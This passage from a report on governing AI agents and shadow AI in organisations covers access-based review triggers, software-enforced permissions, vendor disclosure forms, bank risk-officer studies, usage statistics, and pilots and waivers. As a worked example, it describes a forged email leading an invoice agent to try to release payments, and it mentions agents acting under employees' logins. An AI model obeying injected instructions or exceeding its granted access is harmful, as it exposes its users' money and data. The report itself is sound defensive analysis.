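| Invoice tool as an "email connector", $1,000 a month | Yes | No | Yes |
| Invoice tool as a "frontier AI agent", free pilot | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI agent that summarizes public web pages, $1,000 a month | Yes | Yes | No |

A seller or sponsor can avoid the price rule with a free pilot or separate departmental subscriptions, and the label rule by dropping the word "AI". The label rule is therefore an odd defence against novelty framing, because it applies only when the vendor advertises the tool as AI. Neither tactic avoids the access rule, since the tool needs the same mailboxes whatever its price or name.

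A manager could still understate the access a tool needs, for example by requesting one mailbox for a tool that reads all of them. This works if the request form doesn't limit the tool's actual permissions. But if the tool receives only the permissions on the form, it can't open the other mailboxes, and the manager has to request access to them.

The access rule has gaps too. It misses a clerk who pastes invoices into a public chatbot, because the clerk never requests access. A program that ranks job applicants may need only their uploaded CVs, but a bad ranking could wrongly deny people jobs, so reviewers also need to ask about consequences. The rule also creates more work, because every ordinary email connector now goes to the security team.

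The main evidence for using access as the trigger comes from the incidents with agents, since ordinary access limits would probably have prevented the harm in four of the six. Nobody seems to have compared companies that route requests by access with companies that route them by price.

### Limits that software enforces

An access review is much stronger if software enforces its decision. This usually requires a single system that issues and revokes accounts for both people and programs (central identity). Each account gets only the access it needs (least privilege), and new connections fail until an administrator approves them.

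Suppose a clerk tries to connect the invoice tool to the company's email. The email service refuses the connection because the tool has no approval. An administrator reviews the request and gives the tool its own account, which can read the shared invoices mailbox and create draft payments. A month later, a forged email leads the tool to try to release money. The accounting system rejects the command because the tool's account lacks that permission.

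Both refusals happen regardless of what anyone thinks of the tool or how its vendor describes it, because software checks each request against a list of permissions. Human judgment still matters, but earlier, when somebody decides what the account may do. A chief executive can order an administrator to add a permission, but the system will normally record who added it and when, whereas a skipped review may leave no record.

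These limits control which actions a tool can take, but they don't ensure that an allowed action is wise. The invoice tool could still draft a payment to a fraudster's account, and a clerk would have to notice the error. The limits are also weaker when an agent acts under an employee's own login, as Kiro did at Amazon.

Measured results are scarce. Aona's *How an Australian healthcare organisation cut Shadow AI prompts by 92.8%*, a marketing case study, describes an unnamed customer that blocked unapproved AI tools and steered staff to Microsoft Copilot. After 30 days, staff were submitting 92.8% fewer prompts outside the approved tool. Aona's product includes a browser extension, which would miss prompts that staff typed on their own phones. The customer also introduced the block and the guidance together, so their separate effects are unknown.

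*Shadow AI explained*, a guide from the threat-detection vendor Vectra AI, cites a 2025 IBM finding that 97% of organizations with AI-related breaches lacked proper AI access controls. Judging whether such controls prevent breaches also requires the same percentage for organizations without a breach. If 96% of those lacked controls too, the finding would be almost no evidence that controls work, but it would be much stronger evidence if only 50% did.

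### What disclosure forms tell a reviewer

Limiting the invoice tool's access doesn't show whether it reads invoices correctly. Buyers often ask the vendor about this. Kuehnert and colleagues studied the answers vendors give on the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions from the GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments. More than 300 public-sector organizations use the form. The researchers scored 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from the public sector.

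Two researchers rated the information on each topic as minimal, partial or substantive. Vendors did best at explaining their product's purpose and limits, which were rated substantive in 16 of the 39 forms. Information on training data was rated minimal in 22 forms. Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned some way of measuring performance. One vendor reported "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test data.

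Much of the rest was sales copy. One vendor wrote that its system could "revolutionize government operations", and another answered the question about performance by describing how much time customers would save on writing reports. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, so a form may be the first thing a customer reads about a product. One vendor said it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs". Some buyers were happy with this. A city finance specialist didn't want technical details and asked only how the product would solve the problem.

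So reviewers can learn a product's purpose from the forms, but the answers on training and testing serve largely as marketing. Besides wanting to sell their products, vendors worried that public-records laws would give competitors access to their answers. Many had also built their products on another company's model and had no access to information about its training data, so they couldn't have supplied it even if the questions had been stricter.

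Even a vague answer can help a reviewer who follows it up. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review, and a city could then ask who does the reviewing and what they check. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the form as the start of a conversation and adding audits, pilots or tests. They also advise the coalition not to certify quality on the forms alone, since it mainly checks whether a form is complete.

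The study scored what vendors wrote but didn't examine how buyers used it, so it can't show whether cities that use the form refuse more bad products. A buyer of the invoice tool can avoid much of the problem by testing the tool on old invoices. The buyer can also check what the tool has access to without relying on the vendor, because the permissions are in the buyer's own email and accounting systems.

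### Risk officers with the standing to object

A reviewer who gets a bad answer needs enough standing to act on it. Kevin Hunter knew what to ask Theranos, but Walgreens could ignore the answer. Some of the most detailed evidence on standing comes from banks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) examined 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007.

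For each company and year, they collected six facts about how it managed risk:

- whether it had a chief risk officer or an equivalent
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's, leaving out the officer's stock and options
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
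- whether the committee met more often than average

They combined these facts into one index using principal component analysis, which weights the items to capture as much of their shared variation as possible. They then compared the index with each company's tail risk the following year, defined as the average loss on its shares' worst 5% of trading days. The typical loss was 4.7%.

In the basic comparison across companies, those that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had 5.4% lower tail risk. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself over time, the same rise in the index went with 13.2% lower tail risk. With reductions of this size, the average loss on a very bad day would fall from 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%. Companies that scored higher before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008.

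Ellul and Yerramilli used pay and rank as stand-ins for a risk officer's independence, and didn't observe whether the officer could stop a trade. Companies had to disclose the pay of only their five top earners, and the risk officer was among them in about a fifth of cases, so the pay measure is an estimate for the rest.

The more serious difficulty is that a cautious bank may both pay its risk officer well and avoid dangerous business, in which case the officer might make little difference. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests, which suggested that changes in a bank's appetite for risk couldn't explain the whole result, but they acknowledged that the officer's effect is very hard to separate from the bank's own caution. They also found that banks with heavy losses in the 1998 Russian crisis did not strengthen risk management afterwards more than other banks did, which suggests that a bank's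 attitude to risk is fairly fixed.

The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 US law, later provided a better test. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee on the board, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), Lakshmi Balasubramanyan, Naveen Daniel and colleagues compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that already complied, and banks above the $10 billion threshold with banks below it. They found no evidence that the committees or the officers affected risk.

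*What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarizes the results of 120 versions of the analysis. Risk was significantly lower in 3%, about what chance might produce, and significantly higher in 14%. The remaining 83% showed no significant difference.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Dodd-Frank study tested whether forcing a bank to create a committee or a post makes it safer, while Ellul and Yerramilli's index also reflected the officer's rank and pay. By 2008, every bank in their sample had a chief risk officer, so having one no longer distinguished the banks. A company could appoint a head of AI risk to satisfy a regulator and then ignore that person. The Dodd-Frank study has the better method for establishing cause, so the safest conclusion is that creating the post isn't enough. Giving the officer real standing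 plausibly helps, but these studies don't prove it.

The analogy with AI agents is also loose. A bank's risk officer watches thousands of positions every day, and losses soon show up in the share price. Someone reviewing the invoice tool may make only one decision, and a leak of staff email may never be discovered.

### Whether approved tools replace unapproved ones

Many advocates of approved AI tools repeat the claim that providing them cuts unauthorized use by 89%. A Vectra AI guide attributes the figure to one healthcare system, where it says the tools also saved each clinician 32 minutes a day. The guide later presents the figure as a general rule for employers that provide approved tools, and then attributes it to "healthcare organizations" in the plural.

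Vectra AI attributes the figure to the trade publication Healthcare Brew. Healthcare Brew's *‘Shadow AI’ continues to lurk in healthcare settings* (2026) doesn't contain it, though Vectra AI may have meant another story. TechRadar's *Shadow AI and agents like OpenClaw are hijacking corporate data too easily*, an opinion piece by a director at the company Resilience, repeats it for one unnamed healthcare system without giving a source. The website Knaisoma attributes it to Microsoft. None of these accounts names the healthcare system, gives the number of users before and after, or explains how they were counted, so the figure remains an anecdote about one organization.

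Usage data suggests that an 89% reduction in personal account use isn't typical. According to Vectra AI, the security company Netskope found in 2026 that nearly 47% of people who use generative AI do so through personal accounts. TechTarget's *With shadow AI, sometimes the cure is worse than the disease* reports research in which 79% of organizations provided AI services to their staff. Suppose every AI user at the other 21% used a personal account, and approved tools cut personal account use by 89% at the 79%. The overall share would then be 21% + (79% × 11%), or about 30%, well below Netskope's 47%.

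Approved tools would have to reduce the share of people using personal accounts by about two-thirds to produce the 47% figure. The reduction would be smaller if some staff without an approved tool never had a personal account. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different groups of organizations and some employers allow personal accounts. A reduction of that size would still be well worth having.

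The figures might also measure different things, and counts of users, prompts and leaks can give very different impressions of the same safeguard. An employee who used to send ten questions a day to a personal chatbot and now sends one has cut unapproved use by 90%, but still counts as a personal-account user in Netskope's data. That one question could also contain a customer list. Harmonic Security's analysis of 22.4 million prompts, which Vectra AI also cites, found that about 17% of sensitive data exposures occurred on personal free accounts.

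Surveys show that workers still use unapproved AI tools. TechTarget reports research in which 53% of knowledge workers admitted to using them. If workers were spread evenly across organizations, at least 32% of knowledge workers would be using unapproved tools despite having an approved alternative. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* covers a survey in which 80% of American office workers used AI in their jobs, but only 22% relied exclusively on their employer's tools.

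Healthcare workers' reasons for using unauthorized AI suggest why providing an approved tool solves only part of the problem. In a Wolters Kluwer survey of more than 500 healthcare workers, 17% admitted to using unauthorized AI, Healthcare Brew reports. About a third said their workplace lacked the approved tools they wanted, and nearly half mentioned faster work. An approved tool that is slower than ChatGPT would satisfy neither group. Jessica Lamb, a healthcare partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, told Healthcare Brew that unapproved use had become much less of a problem as employers provided tools and clearer rules. This is one consultant's impression, but it is consistent with these measures reducing unapproved use substantially without eliminating it.

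A convincing test would involve giving the tool to some departments before others and monitoring both groups. The existing evidence falls far short of that. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot*, a study of an approved chatbot at a US children's medical center, notes that there is little data even on how hospital employees use such chatbots.

The claim that bans don't work is also overstated. TechRadar cites a Software AG survey in which 46% of employees said they would keep using unapproved tools after a ban. The other 54% presumably would stop or weren't sure, so a ban might cut the number of users roughly in half. People's predictions about their own obedience aren't very reliable, so the actual drop could be larger or smaller.

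### The case against more review

Adding reviewers can slow an organization down without preventing failures. *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, describes this pattern in surveys of technology professionals by DORA, a software delivery research program that is now part of Google. Teams that needed approval for changes from someone outside the team, such as a manager or a change board, released software less often and took longer to get changes into use and to restore service after a failure. Yet their changes failed about as often as other teams' changes.

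One likely reason is that an outsider reads a summary of the change and can't easily spot the faulty line. Waiting also encourages teams to save up their work. If a board meets once a month, a team may submit 20 changes together, and when something breaks, the team has 20 possible causes instead of one. DORA's researchers favour review by a colleague who knows the code, backed by automated tests.

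These are correlations, and a company may set up a change board because its systems keep failing, which would hide any benefit from the board. The failure rate also counts only changes that disrupt a service, so an agent with access to every mailbox could leak data for a year without adding to it. Such a leak can't be undone, even though programmers can often reverse a bad change in minutes.

DORA's findings are therefore a good argument against sending every edit of the invoice tool's instructions to a committee. A colleague could check the edit and rerun the tool on old invoices. The findings are a much weaker argument for letting the tool's developers authorize it to release payments.

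The financial case for more governance can also be overstated. Vectra AI cites an IBM study in which breaches cost $670,000 more at organizations with a lot of shadow AI, and concludes that a governance program costing less than that per year "pays for itself against a single breach". But most organizations won't have a breach every year. If the annual chance is 20%, the expected saving is $134,000 a year, assuming that shadow AI caused the entire difference and that the program eliminates it.

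### Fast review, pilots and waivers

Review can be strict without being slow if reviewers can spend less time on safe requests. Suppose a security team can finish ten reviews a week but receives twelve requests. After six months, 52 requests are waiting, and a new one waits more than five weeks for review. If four of the twelve fit a pattern the team has already approved, such as reading one shared mailbox with no power to send or pay, an administrator can grant those the same day. The team then receives only eight requests a week, so the backlog shrinks and the team has time to examine the invoice tool's request for payment access properly.

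Rader and Brownstein (2026) similarly argue in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* that health systems need to evaluate AI faster, with transparent governance that involves the people affected. Their paper is a commentary and does not test this claim. Alex Tyrrell of Wolters Kluwer cautions in Healthcare Brew that IT departments usually approve a tool for one particular use. A pre-approved pattern should therefore specify both the permissions and the task, because a product that is safe for summarizing invoices may be dangerous for paying them.

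A pilot reduces risk only if it limits access as well as time. A three-month trial that gives an agent access to every mailbox can expose all the email on the first day. The invoice tool could start with copies of 500 old invoices and no connection to live systems, then move to one mailbox where it can only write drafts. A company that wants to learn about agents quickly would still learn most of what it needs this way.

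The tool's account should be set to expire automatically on a fixed date, such as 30 June, because a plan to tighten permissions later leaves access in place if nobody acts. Suppliers may go unpaid if the account expires when payments are due, so the system should warn the tool's owner a couple of weeks ahead.

The same principle applies to a waiver. A usable waiver for the invoice tool might read: "Nobody has tested this tool for prompt injection. The finance director accepts that risk until 30 June. Until then, the tool may read one mailbox and draft payments, and a clerk will confirm every change of bank details by phone." This states the missing check, the person responsible, the substitute safeguards and the end date. The person responsible should be someone who would have to answer for a loss and can switch the tool off, which rules out a committee.

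Someone other than the owner should decide whether to renew a waiver, or a sponsor could extend it indefinitely. A company might allow one renewal and then require either the missing test or the tool's removal. It should also record all its waivers in one register, along with the access each tool received. Managers could then check whether "frontier" products get waivers more often than ordinary software with similar permissions.

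These features are still only recommendations. US bank regulators attach similar conditions to urgent exceptions and the Pentagon's waiver board doesn't have to, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of the results. The Dodd-Frank results are a reason for some doubt, because a named owner can become a formality just as a mandatory risk officer can, for example when a finance director signs forty waivers a month, probably without reading them.
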